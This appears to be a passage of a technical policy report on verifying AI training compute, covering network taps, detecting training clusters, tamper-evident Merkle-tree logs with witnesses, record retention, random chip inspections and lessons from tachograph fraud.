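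Storage is a problem in either position. A single tap would fill a 1 TB drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds. With one tap recording 100 GB a second on each of its 12,500 servers, the example cluster would collect more than three billion terabytes in 29 days. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that taps keep random samples or process the data immediately.

Besides finding groups of chips that worked together, the taps that Baker and colleagues propose are meant to sample the data and programs sent to each chip. The auditor would rerun some of the work on computers that both sides have secured, then check that the cluster ran only the declared code. Baker and colleagues call that check an unsolved problem. Encryption between chips would also block it unless the operator shared the keys in some limited way.

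Finding groups of chips is much easier. It requires only the endpoints, size and time of each transfer, which usually remain readable even when the contents are encrypted. A tap that discarded the contents would avoid most of the storage problem and reveal less about the work, although a customer may consider even the pattern of links sensitive.

### The Oxford design for a site's boundary

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, April 2026) proposes putting the taps at the edge of the data centre instead, with a gateway for all traffic between the chips and the outside world. As in the system Cankaya outlined two months later, the auditor receives only hashes, while the operator keeps the original data and supplies samples of it for reruns.

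Neither side has to trust the other's processors, because passive splitters in the optical cables give each side a copy of what the other's equipment sends. The operator can therefore confirm that only hashes leave the site. The gateway also replaces or standardises details such as message timing, which could otherwise carry hidden information.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the bandwidth and storage needed for 100,000 GPUs that each generate 2,000 tokens a second for users. They expect existing hardware to handle the roughly 40 GB a second that would leave the site. With a separate hash for every token, the auditor would store 200 petabytes (PB, thousands of terabytes) of hashes a year, and the operator would store 1,260 PB of data. Drives for the operator's data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. The estimates are deliberately high, and hashing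 longer stretches of traffic together would greatly reduce the number of hashes.

Nobody has built the gateway. The researchers simulated it in software at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,600 times slower than a typical link at a data centre's edge. They expect a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

The design doesn't record traffic between chips, so it can't show which of them worked together. Cankaya and colleagues leave tapping those links to later work. They also don't cover the physical security of the site, undeclared data centres, or whether declared work complies with the rules. Even at the boundary, they estimate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak up to 40 megabits a second in its answers to users, because a rerun doesn't reproduce a model's output exactly. In this worst case, a 1 TB model could leave the site in under three days.

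The gateway would mainly help auditors of training compute tell whether a group of chips inside the building was exchanging model updates with chips elsewhere.

### Other reasons for chips to communicate

A connected group isn't necessarily a training run. Nor does a run necessarily form a single group with fixed members.

On almost any cluster, chips in every job read data from the same storage servers and save their work there. If the auditor treats those servers as ordinary points in the graph, all the jobs merge into one. The auditor should therefore leave storage out when forming groups but keep records of its traffic, since one chip can write data there for another to read. Some switches cause a similar problem because they can add up gradients themselves, and a chip's log might then list the switch as its partner. The log would have to identify the chips on the other side of the switch.

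Faults also change a group's membership. Cankaya and colleagues estimate one unexpected failure for every 50,000 GPU-hours, based on Meta's experience of training Llama 3. At that rate, the example cluster would have about 48 failures a day and 1,400 during the run. If the operator replaces the failed chips, an auditor who looked only for identical groups would lose track of the run. Matching groups that share most of their chips from one day to the next would work better.

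Large-scale inference also produces lasting groups of chips, because a model may be too big for one server. Some services process prompts on one set of chips and generate text on another, which requires regular transfers between them. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that decentralised networks can split a single request across distant machines. Inference has no burst of gradients at the end of each step, so the timing and size of the transfers should help distinguish it from training.

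Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. Some chips generate answers, while others use those answers to adjust the model and send back new weights. The two groups can exchange data much less often than the chips adjusting the model exchange gradients with each other. An auditor who ignores links with little traffic might therefore count only the chips that adjust the model. This could leave out a large part of the computation if the regulator counts generating answers as part of training.

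### Training that communicates rarely

Removing weak links is riskier when developers use training methods that need little communication. In these, several groups of chips each train their own copy of the model for many steps before combining the changes. In January 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that one such method, Streaming DiLoCo, achieved similar quality with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth on models with up to four billion parameters.

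Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model released in 2026, cut communication further. Its 20 copies exchanged updates only once every 30 steps and compressed them by a factor of 146. An uncompressed update in 32-bit numbers would be 288 GB, so each copy sent about 2 GB at a time. Overall, each copy sent roughly 4,400 times less data than if it had sent a full update at every step.

It is unclear how much this method lowers a model's quality. Covenant-72B reportedly performs about as well as Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 70B, but its developers didn't compare it with the same model trained conventionally. Twenty copies is also far fewer than the almost 1,400 there would be if each rack of 72 chips in the example cluster trained its own. It is uncertain how well the method would work at that scale.

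*Beyond Training* argues that such methods can make each machine's computing and bandwidth use indistinguishable from work unrelated to AI, which would defeat monitoring that looks for concentrated training. This seems too strong for logs kept on the chip, because chips that share one copy of the model still have to exchange a lot of data, and their logs would record it. The argument is more persuasive for switch records and taps between servers, because a copy that fits inside one server produces no heavy traffic outside it.

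Even with logs on the chip, an auditor could miss the links between copies of the model. With a trillion parameters and Covenant-72B's compression, each update would be about 27 GB. At ten seconds a step, this averages 91 MB a second, less than 0.1% of the capacity of a link that carries 100 GB a second. A threshold that removes routine background traffic could easily remove these updates too, making one run look like many small ones. The auditor should therefore keep weak links that recur at regular intervals, and treat the size of a connected group as the minimum size of the run.

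## Building a log that shows tampering

Records of operations, energy and links between chips may sit on the operator's machines for months before an auditor collects them. As Schneier and Kelsey point out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, no cryptographic method can stop the owner of a disk from deleting its contents. A well-designed log can only ensure that an auditor notices the deletion.

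Suppose that a chip in the example cluster writes one record an hour, or 696 over the 29-day run. The log should expose each of these failures:

| Failure | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed record | Record 300 now shows a lower total | Hash chain and signature |
| Deleted record | Record 301 follows record 299 | Hash chain and signature |
| Cut-off end | The log stops at record 600 | A fresh, signed reading of the chip's counter |
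| Rollback | The chip returns to its state after record 600 and writes the last 96 records again | A counter that cannot go backwards |
| Two versions | Two auditors receive different logs | Outside witnesses |
| Silent chip | The chip never sends a record | A list of chips from another source |

### Chaining and signing the records

In a hash chain, the hash stored with each record also covers the hash before it:

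chain value 300 = hash(chain value 299, record 300)

Changing or deleting record 300 therefore changes every later chain value. An auditor who already holds the last value can detect the change by recomputing the chain from the records. Without a value obtained earlier, the auditor can't detect it, because the operator could alter record 300 and recalculate the remaining 397 values in a fraction of a second.

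The chip therefore signs each chain value with a private key that never leaves the chip. The operator can still recalculate hashes but can't produce the signatures. Since the last chain value depends on every earlier record, one valid signature on it covers the whole log.

### Counters and clocks

A chain is still valid if its last records are missing. To detect this, the auditor sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs together with its current record number. If the signed record number is 696 and the log ends at 600, the last 96 records are missing.

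The test fails if someone can restore the chip's memory to an earlier state. The chip would then return 600 and sign a second set of records from 601 onwards. The record number should therefore come from a monotonic counter, which can only go up.

Such a counter has to handle a power cut that comes just before it saves its value. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a chip without a backup capacitor could round the count up each time it starts. A power cut would then leave a gap in the numbering, which the auditor can see, instead of causing the chip to use a number twice. Another option is to permanently burn a fuse each time the count goes up. Fuses suit only rare events, such as replacing a key, because five years of hourly records would need almost 44,000 of them.

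A counter shows the order of the records but not when the chip wrote them. The chip needs a clock for that, and O'Gara and colleagues want one that resists attempts to speed it up or slow it down by changing its temperature or power supply. The auditor can also narrow down when a record was written without relying on the chip's clock. If a record contains a random number that the auditor issued on 3 September and is covered by a hash that the auditor received on 4 September, the chip must have written it between those two events.

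### Erasing old keys

A signing key may leak through a firmware flaw or because someone opens the chip. If the chip has always used the same key, whoever obtains it can forge the chip's entire history. A log is forward-secure if a stolen key cannot be used to forge records made before the theft.

Schneier and Kelsey achieve this with a secret that changes after every record:

1. Before the log starts, the logging machine and a trusted machine share a secret.
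2. For each record, the logging machine uses the secret to calculate a code for the chain value. Nobody can calculate the right code without the secret.
3. It hashes the secret to produce the next one.
4. It erases the old secret.

Nobody can run the hash backwards, so a thief who takes the secret after record 480 can forge record 481 but not record 480. The trusted machine kept the first secret and can hash it forward to check any record. *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2001) precisely defines this kind of protection and gives constructions with proofs of security.

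The protection depends on the machine deleting a secret beyond recovery, which Schneier and Kelsey assume it can do. Flash memory often keeps old copies of overwritten data, and memory that erases cleanly usually loses its contents when the power fails. A metering chip would need storage that keeps data through a power failure and can also erase it reliably.

*SealFS* (Soriano-Salvador and Guardiola-Múzquiz, 2021) describes another way to get the same protection, which is to fill a storage device with random data in advance and give the auditor a copy. For each new log entry, the machine uses part of the data and then erases that part. If each hourly record used 32 bytes, a chip would need only 1.4 megabytes of random data for five years.

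Sharing secrets with the auditor creates a problem between rival states, because an auditor who knows the first secret could forge records and accuse the operator of a violation. If the chip signs its records instead, the auditor needs only the chip's public key, which can't be used to forge them. The chip could create a new pair of keys each day, sign the new public key with the old private key, and erase the old private key. Someone who stole the key on day 20 couldn't re-sign the records of the first 19 days.

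Schneier and Kelsey also protect the beginning and end of the log. The trusted machine acknowledges each new log, so nobody can delete the whole file and claim that it never existed. When the log closes, the logging machine writes a final record and erases its last secret, which prevents anyone from cutting the log short and adding a false ending. The obvious times to open and close an AI chip's log are when the chip is added to a register and when it is retired. A chip that breaks will leave no final record, and the auditor would probably have to inspect it.

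### A Merkle tree with eight records

A hash chain is cumbersome for an auditor checking a single record, because the operator has to supply everything between that record and the latest signed value. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, calculate that in a log of 80 million events this would take 40 million hashes on average, or 800 megabytes. Their design uses a Merkle tree and needs about three kilobytes. The tree combines hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash, the root, remains.

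A real SHA-256 hash has up to 78 digits. This example uses three-digit hashes so that readers can check it by hand. To combine two hashes, multiply the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, add the results and keep the last three digits. Records 1 and 2 have the hashes 412 and 087, which give 3 × 412 + 7 × 087 = 1,845, so the combined hash is 845.

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Records 1 to 8 | 412, 087, 563, 294, 738, 651, 120, 905 |
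| Pairs | 845 (records 1–2), 747 (3–4), 771 (5–6), 695 (7–8) |
| Groups of four | 764 (records 1–4), 178 (5–8) |
| Root | 538 |

#### Proving that the log contains a record

An auditor who holds the root, 538, wants to know whether record 6 is in the log. The operator supplies the record and three hashes: 738, 695 and 764. The auditor hashes the record, gets 651, and works upwards:

- 738 and 651 give 771
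- 771 and 695 give 178
- 764 and 178 give 538

The result matches the root, so the record is unchanged and in the log at that position. This check is called an inclusion proof. If someone had altered the record so that its hash was 652, the same steps would have produced 685.

#### Proving that a later log extends an earlier one

When the log held only six records, its root combined 764 (records 1–4) with 771 (records 5–6), which gives 689. Suppose the auditor kept that number. After two more records, the operator presents the new root, 538, and has to show that the first six records are still the same. The operator supplies 764, 771 and 695, and the auditor uses them twice:

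- For the old root, 764 and 771 give 689
- For the new root, 771 and 695 give 178, and then 764 and 178 give 538

The same two hashes, 764 and 771, stand for the first six records in both trees, so nobody has changed, removed or reordered those records. This check is called a consistency proof, and it also exposes a rollback of the log. The auditor didn't have to see any of the eight records.

The three-digit version is only for illustration, since anyone could quickly find a false record that produced the right root. Nobody knows how to do that with SHA-256. Real logs also hash single records and pairs slightly differently, so nobody can pass off a pair as a record.

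#### Larger logs

Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. For a billion records, the proof contains 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes in total. The example cluster of 100,000 chips would write 876 million hourly records in a year, so a proof of this size could check any one of them. A consistency proof needs at most one more hash.

Crosby and Wallach also let each branch of the tree carry a summary of the records below it, such as the highest value or the earliest and latest times. The hashes cover these summaries too. An auditor could ask for every record from August and confirm that the answer was complete, because the summaries of the omitted branches would show that those branches contain nothing from that month. Summaries could presumably also hold the number of operations, so that the total for the whole site could not be changed without changing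 the root hash.

### Witnesses

A consistency proof compares only the roots that the auditor holds. An operator could therefore maintain two trees, one for a domestic regulator and one for a treaty inspectorate, and each tree would pass all of its auditor's checks. The auditors would discover this only by comparing their roots with each other.

Crosby and Wallach propose that anyone who receives a root immediately pass it on to several auditors, at least one of whom must be honest. The log could instead publish its roots where everyone sees the same ones. For a related service that proves when a document existed, they suggest publishing in a newspaper.

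Witnesses make the comparison routine. A witness is an outside organisation that keeps the last root it signed. When the log produces a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof between the two and countersigns the new root if the proof is valid. Auditors accept only roots with enough countersignatures. The witness never sees a record and stores only one root per log.

How many countersignatures are enough depends on the number of witnesses. Suppose there are five:

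| Signatures required | Witnesses who must sign both versions for two conflicting logs to pass | Witnesses who can block a root by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |

If only two signatures were required, the operator could show one version to two witnesses and another version to two others without any of them breaking the rules. Requiring four looks better for an agreement between rival states. If each state appointed two witnesses and they agreed on the fifth, neither state's witnesses could approve two versions on their own. Either pair could halt the log by refusing to sign, but everyone would see the refusal, whereas a second version would be secret.

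Crosby and Wallach stress that a log is tamper-evident only if somebody checks it. An operator who knows that nobody will check a particular root can falsify whatever it covers. Auditors can check a random selection of roots, but this works best against repeated tampering. If they check one root in a hundred, an operator who issues a single false root has a 99% chance of escaping notice, while one who issues 300 has a chance of about 5%.

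### What public certificate logs have taught

Merkle-tree logs are already used on a large scale in Certificate Transparency, a system that helps protect websites against impostors. Companies called certification authorities issue the certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites. If an authority issues a site's certificate to the wrong party, that party can pose as the site. Certificate Transparency puts certificates into public logs, where the site's owner can look for any it did not request.

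When someone submits a certificate, the log returns a signed timestamp, which commits the operator to adding the certificate to the tree. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling explain in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that anyone who holds the timestamp can later request an inclusion proof. If the log cannot provide one, the timestamp is evidence against the operator. A metering log could issue similar receipts to chips. If each chip included its latest receipt in its next record, the operator couldn't plausibly claim later that the earlier record had never arrived.

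Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that the operator of a dishonest log could show different versions to different users, but their specification doesn't include a remedy. Until there is one, they write, users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. A newer proposal, Merkle Tree certificates, addresses this by building outside checks into every certificate. Each authority logs everything it issues, and other organisations verify and countersign the log. A metering log should include such witnesses from the start, since its operator may be the party under inspection.

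A fault in a log can also look like tampering. In 2021, a single flipped bit left DigiCert's Yeti 2022, a public certificate log, with a signed root that didn't match its records. The probable cause was a hardware error, but DigiCert couldn't correct the log without contradicting a root it had already published, and the log stopped accepting certificates. An auditor of AI chips would need a procedure for such cases, because a regulator that treats every mismatch as fraud will eventually accuse an honest operator.

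Many newer logs publish the tree as ordinary files, from which users assemble the proofs themselves, but the mathematics stays the same. In the developers' discussion *reference code for validating Merkle consistency proofs* (2025), one participant points to the same checking code in software for both the older and the newer kind of log.

Certificate Transparency's designers intended browsers to reject certificates that no log contains, which would give certificate authorities a strong reason to submit everything. But a trained AI model works equally well whether or not the chips that trained it reported their hours, so a chip operator has no comparable reason to submit its records unless a law or the chip's own hardware makes reporting a condition of use.

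### What the log would cost

Crosby and Wallach tested their design on 80 million entries from ordinary server logs, using one core of a desktop processor. Even that machine would have been fast enough for the example cluster:

| Task | Per second |
|---|---|
| Records that 100,000 chips produce, at one an hour each | 28 |
| Adding records and signing a new root for each | 1,750 |
| Adding records while another machine signs | 10,500 |
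| Proving inclusion of recent records, held in memory | 8,600 |
| Proving inclusion of records from anywhere in the log | 32 |

Signing took 83% of the time in the first of these tests, and a metering log could avoid most of that work by signing one root for a whole batch of records. Proofs for older records were slow because the disk had to find them. Even so, proofs for a random sample of 10,000 records from the whole log would have taken about five minutes. With the shorter keys used at the time, the same machine would have needed about ten hours to check the chips' own signatures on all 69.6 million records from the run.

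These figures are for the server that keeps the log. The chip has to do little more each hour than calculate a hash and a signature and save a counter, which should not noticeably slow training.

Protecting the key from the chip's owner is likely to cost much more. O'Gara and colleagues note that most research on tamper protection concerns smart cards and other small, low-power devices. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so a sealed enclosure has to let heat out without giving anyone a way in. Some commercial security modules already erase their keys when they detect an intrusion, but they may not be able to do this without power. Designers could instead derive the key from tiny manufacturing irregularities in the enclosure. Opening the enclosure would change the irregularities and destroy the key, even with the power off.

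Nobody appears to have built such a log on an AI accelerator, so nobody has measured how much this protection would add to a chip's price, power consumption or failure rate. The encouraging figures above come from software on a general-purpose computer whose owner was not trying to extract a key.

### False readings and missing chips

These protections apply to a record only after the chip has created it. If the reading was already false, the log will preserve it with valid signatures and proofs.

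Schneier and Kelsey concede that someone who takes over a machine can leave the old entries alone and keep writing plausible new ones. They expect the machine to log signs of tampering, which an intruder would want to delete, but a break-in that triggers no sensor leaves no entry. Even an entry that records a break-in may give a false time. An auditor who finds that a chip is compromised may therefore have to doubt its readings as far back as the last physical inspection.

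A chip that reports nothing is harder to find than a false reading, because none of the proofs cover it. The log will be internally consistent without it, and the witnesses will have no reason to refuse a root. The auditor can notice the gap only by comparing the log with outside information, such as the manufacturer's sales records or a count of the chips in the building.

The chips themselves could supply part of such a list. Schneier and Kelsey describe a protocol in which machines regularly exchange their latest chain values, and each records the other's value in its own log. This makes it harder to rewrite one machine's history, because its partners' logs would no longer match it. If AI chips did the same whenever they worked together, a chip that never reported would still appear by name in its partners' records. This works only if at least one of those partners reports, so ten thousand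 chips that exchanged data only with one another and sent nothing to the log would leave no trace in it.

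## Storing, retrieving and inspecting the records

An auditor can check a chip against its log only if the log still exists at the inspection, which may come years after the training run. Storing the log that long costs little, because readings of a chip's activity take up far less space than the data the chip works on.

### How much data there is

Rahman and Tajdari's monitor took nine readings a second. At four bytes each, that gives:

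9 × 4 bytes × 31,536,000 seconds ≈ 1.1 GB per chip a year

A minute-by-minute summary, or the hourly record proposed earlier, would need much less:

| Record | One chip, per year | 100,000 chips, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nine readings every second | 1.1 GB | 114 TB |
| One 200-byte summary a minute | 105 MB | 10.5 TB |
| One 200-byte record an hour | 1.75 MB | 175 GB |

Adding a 64-byte signature to every second's readings would nearly triple the figure in the top row, so a chip should instead sign a hash of the readings from a longer period.

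An auditor can learn as much about the quantity of computation from summaries as from the individual readings, provided the summaries include running totals, but it is harder to tell what kind of work the chip was doing. For example, a chip that works steadily at half power has the same one-minute average as a chip that alternates every second between full power and none. A summary that also included the minimum, maximum and standard deviation of each signal would distinguish those two cases and still fit in 200 bytes, but it would not preserve the order of the readings.

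Old one-second readings also become more useful as classifiers learn to recognise new disguises. An auditor could search last year's readings for a disguise discovered this year, which would not be possible if only averages had been kept.

### Where to keep the records

| | In the chip | In the server | In the operator's central storage | With the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Kilobytes to a few megabytes | Terabytes | As much as necessary | As much as necessary |
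| Wear | A problem if the chip often rewrites the same memory | Negligible at these volumes | Negligible | Negligible |
| After a power cut | Flash and fuses keep their data; ordinary memory loses it | Drives keep all but the last moments | Drives keep all but the last moments | Unaffected |
| Who can read or change the data | Only the firmware, if its protection holds | The operator | The operator | The auditor, and anyone who breaks into its systems |

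Small flash chips typically survive about 100,000 rewrites of the same block. An AI chip that saved a counter to one block every hour would wear out that block in about 11 years, but saving it every minute would wear out the block in about ten weeks. Spreading the writes over many blocks would make the memory last longer.

Baker and colleagues suggest ordinary memory with a continuous power supply as another option. The auditor would need evidence that the power had never failed. To get it, the auditor could give the chip a password to hold in that memory when it starts up. A chip that had since lost power could not return the password.

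The best arrangement is to leave the bulky records with the operator and give the auditor only their hashes. In Shavit's design, for example, the records include snapshots of model weights. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so one snapshot every ten days could produce up to 2.9 TB a year per chip and 290 PB across the example cluster. The hashes of all those snapshots would total 117 MB.

If the chip sends its hashes to the auditor's server, Shavit proposes that it wait for an acknowledgement before resuming work. This ensures that each hash arrives, but a network fault could halt training. A chip at a site with no outside connection would store its hashes locally. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this kind of logging is one to five years away.

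Usage readings could work the same way. Each hourly record would contain a hash of that hour's one-second readings, and the auditor would ask to see the readings only for the chips and hours it selected. A leak from the auditor's systems would then reveal very little. However, nobody can reconstruct deleted readings from their hash, so the rules would have to count missing readings as a failed check. Otherwise, an operator could delete any that were incriminating.

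An auditor may need training data and users' prompts to rerun work, but these are more sensitive than usage readings. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping them for perhaps only a few days when nothing looks wrong, or letting large customers store their own. The auditor could also pick a small random sample from a list of hashes, so that the operator has to keep only the data in that sample. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing data costs on the order of 0.01% of what it costs to run a large model on it, so the main objection to storage is confidentiality rather than expense.

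### How long to keep them

A record from the first day of a run has to survive the rest of the run, the wait before the developer declares or releases the model, and the time the law allows for bringing a case. In the United States, federal agencies generally have five years from a violation to seek a civil penalty. The Supreme Court held in *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013) that this period starts when a fraud occurs, not when the agency discovers it. With generous allowances for the other stages, the calculation might be:

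1 year of training + 6 months before release + 5 years to bring a case + 6 months to finish an inspection = 7 years

The period should start from the date of each record, not from the model's release, because an undeclared model has no release date.

Existing AI laws mostly require developers to keep documents about their systems, whereas financial laws require firms to keep the underlying records:

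| Law | What to keep | For how long | Protection against changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Logs of the system in use | At least six months | No specific rule |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models from outside the EU | Technical documentation, including training compute; the developer's EU representative holds a copy | Ten years after release | No specific rule |
| California's SB 53 | Unredacted versions of documents published with redactions | Five years | No specific rule |
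| Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission | Brokers' daily transaction records and ledgers | Six years, the first two in an easily accessible place | Storage that prevents overwriting, or a complete history of changes |
| EU financial markets directive (MiFID II) | Records of services and transactions, including some phone calls | Five years, or seven if the regulator asks | Regulators must be able to detect changes |

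None of the AI rules in the table would preserve records of the chip-hours used in a declared training run. A European regulator could have a ten-year-old document stating a model's training compute but no usage records to check it against. American export law has a similar gap. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the law's general record-keeping rules don't cover chip inventories, although foreign data centres with a special authorisation must keep them and report twice a year.

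A metering law could set different retention periods for different records, such as one year for one-second readings, seven for minute summaries and ten for hourly records. The example cluster would then need about 190 TB of storage. At the price Baker and colleagues use, $90 for a 2 TB drive, the drives would cost about $8,500. Professional storage with backups would cost several times more, but still very little compared with the cost of 100,000 AI chips.

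### An inspection, step by step

Signed records show what a chip reported, but someone has to check now and then that the chip and its meter are genuine. An inspection could go as follows:

1. The auditor obtains the register of chips and the latest root hash of the log. It does this before choosing any chips, so that the operator can't adjust either one to suit the choice.
2. The auditor draws chips at random and names them at short notice.
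3. An inspector finds each chip, compares its serial number with the register and has the chip sign a fresh random number.
4. The inspector checks the firmware version and looks for physical damage.
5. The chip reports its record number, running totals and latest chain value, all signed.
6. The auditor picks some hours at random, obtains the one-second readings from the operator and compares their hashes with those in the log.
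7. The operator explains any gaps, and the auditor checks the explanations against repair records and electricity use.

The signature in step 3 is necessary because serial numbers are easy to forge. Avellar and Grunewald cite a 2026 American indictment alleging that smugglers passed off non-working replica servers with copied serial-number labels as equipment they had already shipped to China. The physical check in step 4 is for detecting tampering. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its electronic protections, but expects most such attacks to leave damage that is very hard to hide.

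Inspectors could also examine chips outside the data centre. Shavit would let the operator send the chips to a neutral site after removing storage drives that hold sensitive data. For export controls, Avellar and Grunewald propose giving owners 24 to 48 hours to ship a named chip to a nearby American embassy or trade office. Meeting the deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country. Sending in a chip would work for metering only if the memory containing the log travelled with it.

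### How many chips to check

Call a chip implicated if inspecting it would reveal an undeclared run or a tampered meter, and let *p* be the share of chips that are implicated. One random check misses them with probability 1 − p. If the checks are independent, all *n* of them miss with probability (1 − p)^n, so:

probability of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With 1% of chips implicated, 300 checks give 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

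| Share of chips implicated | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips used in the run, not on the size of the fleet, so large runs are much easier to catch than small ones. At 40% utilisation, completing a run of 10^26 FLOP within a year takes about 8,000 H100s. That is 8% of the example cluster, and 36 checks would probably find one of them. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 800 chips, and finding one of those would probably take 373 checks.

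These figures assume that the auditor draws chips individually. Inspecting all eight chips in a server would be quicker, but those chips have usually done the same work. If the implicated chips fill whole servers, checking 38 servers gives only a 32% chance of finding one, even though it covers 304 chips.

The same formula applies to sampling parts of one log. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a way for customers to check that a provider fine-tuned a model as promised. The method divides the work into blocks. If someone has altered 100 of 1,000 blocks, checking ten at random finds an altered one about 65% of the time. Similarly, Aarne and Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes thoroughly testing one in every thousand new chips, which would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised chips.

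#### Shavit's estimates

Shavit calculates how many chips an auditor would have to inspect each year for a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end:

| Size of run | Owner has 100,000 chips | Owner has 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

The calculation assumes that every chip runs at an H100's full speed. This is cautious, because at a realistic utilisation the run would occupy more chips and be easier to find. The figure of 60 is also high, since Shavit's formula gives about 45. The table appears to use an approximation that is accurate only when a small share of the owner's chips takes part. At one snapshot every ten days, a chip that has worked on the run for 30 days has a 95% chance of holding at least one snapshot from it.

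Other assumptions favour the auditor. The estimates guarantee detection only for runs at least twice the stated size, because a snapshot taken before a run crosses the limit doesn't prove a violation. An auditor enforcing a limit of 10^26 FLOP would therefore have to plan for runs of half that size, which doubles the number of checks. Shavit also assumes that one snapshot is enough to prove a violation, which depends on solving the open problem of checking training transcripts.

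An owner would gain little by using fewer chips for longer, because each chip would then face more rounds of inspection. Several owners who each contributed a few chips would be harder to catch, so Shavit suggests treating all their chips as one pool. If the world had ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP would take 232,000 checks a year. At 1,000 checks per inspector a year, that would require 232 inspectors; the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. The estimate depends heavily on the pace of inspection, which nobody has tested, and the workload grows in proportion to the number of chips.

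### Chips that fail or change hands

A random draw will sometimes pick a chip that the operator no longer has. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, the example cluster would lose about 450 chips a year and 36 during its 29-day run. The rate is only a rough guide, because it is based on about five replacements a year.

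| Event | What the operator should do | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off | Record when and why | The chip's own log of when it had power |
| Failed | Report it and keep the chip | Its identity, and any memory that still works |
| Replaced | Register the new chip | Whether the new log starts when the old one stops |
| Resold | Close the log with a signed total | Whether the buyer's log starts from the same total |
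| Scrapped | Store the chip, then have it destroyed under supervision | The chip's identity before its destruction |

Aarne and Petrie propose a power log because an owner might switch off a chip to tamper with it. They would also send failed chips to a trusted facility for destruction. Without supervision, an operator could report a working chip as scrapped and keep using it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests storing chips for a set period before destroying them, so that any that escaped destruction would be obsolete by then.

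*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a register to which chip manufacturers, sellers and resellers report every transfer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a scheme in which the last registered holder is responsible if a chip disappears. This rule gives sellers a reason to make sure the buyer registers the chip. The seller should still have to keep its own records of the chip for the full seven years, since the buyer has no reason to preserve them.

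Some records will be lost even at an honest site. If the chip still works, its running totals cover the gap. If it has failed, the auditor can assume that it ran at peak speed throughout the missing time. For 36 failed chips with no records from the 29-day run, this adds at most 9 × 10^22 FLOP, or less than 0.1% of the total, which an honest operator can easily accept. For 5,000 missing chips, it would add 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the European threshold, and the auditor should investigate before accepting that they had all failed.

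## Fraud against tachographs, smart meters and cash registers

Nobody has yet run a metering system for AI chips, so nobody knows how operators would try to cheat one. But the law already requires several other recorders that their users can profit from falsifying. Three of these, tachographs, smart meters and cash registers, have a long history of fraud, although the published figures cover only the fraud that inspectors noticed.

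### Tachographs

A tachograph records when a lorry driver drives and rests. EU law limits driving hours because tired drivers cause accidents, and a haulier who ignores the limits gets more work out of each driver and vehicle. In a digital tachograph, a motion sensor on the gearbox sends signals to a head unit near the driver. The Norwegian Public Roads Administration's *Digital tachographs* explains that the sensor and head unit are paired and encrypt the signals between them, and that the head unit records any attempt to tamper with the connection. Each driver also has a personal card that links the record to them.

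People tampered with tachographs well before the devices were digital. Hansard (1998), the record of the British Parliament, records 681 offences of interfering with tachographs or their records in England and Wales in 1996–97. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024) counts 1.53 million offences of all kinds at roadside checks in 2021 and 2022. A companion Commission document classes 6% of these as manipulation or misuse of the tachograph, up from 4% in the previous two years. That 6% is about 92,000 offences, or one for every 39 vehicles checked.

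The share of roadside offences classed as manipulation or misuse isn't a reliable rate of fraud, because it includes misuse as well as manipulation, one vehicle can account for several offences, and inspectors don't stop lorries at random. National figures are even harder to compare. Manipulation and misuse made up 39% of roadside offences in Malta, but Malta reported checking only 22 vehicles.

Roadside inspectors may miss a lot of tachograph fraud. Britain's vehicle inspectorate, the DVSA, found 440 offences in foreign lorries during 223,000 roadside checks in 2016–17, according to Transport Operator's *‘Undetectable’ tacho cheating by foreign operators* (2017). The DVSA suspected manipulation in another 400 foreign lorries but could not prove it because the fraud was too sophisticated.

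#### How inspectors find it

Inspectors detect some fraud because the record contradicts something they can see. Commercial Motor's *Drivers' hours falsification* describes a lorry that police stopped after its tachograph had shown the driver at rest while he was driving. Investigators then found 13 false records. They can also use data from vehicle trackers, which many hauliers install to get cheaper insurance. Because these trackers aren't meant for enforcing driving hours, a driver who falsifies the tachograph may not think to falsify the tracker too.

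In 2021 and 2022, inspectors found 3.81 offences per 100 working days examined at hauliers' premises, compared with 2.11 at the roadside. A likely reason is that inspectors at an office can compare weeks of records with one another and with the company's other documents.

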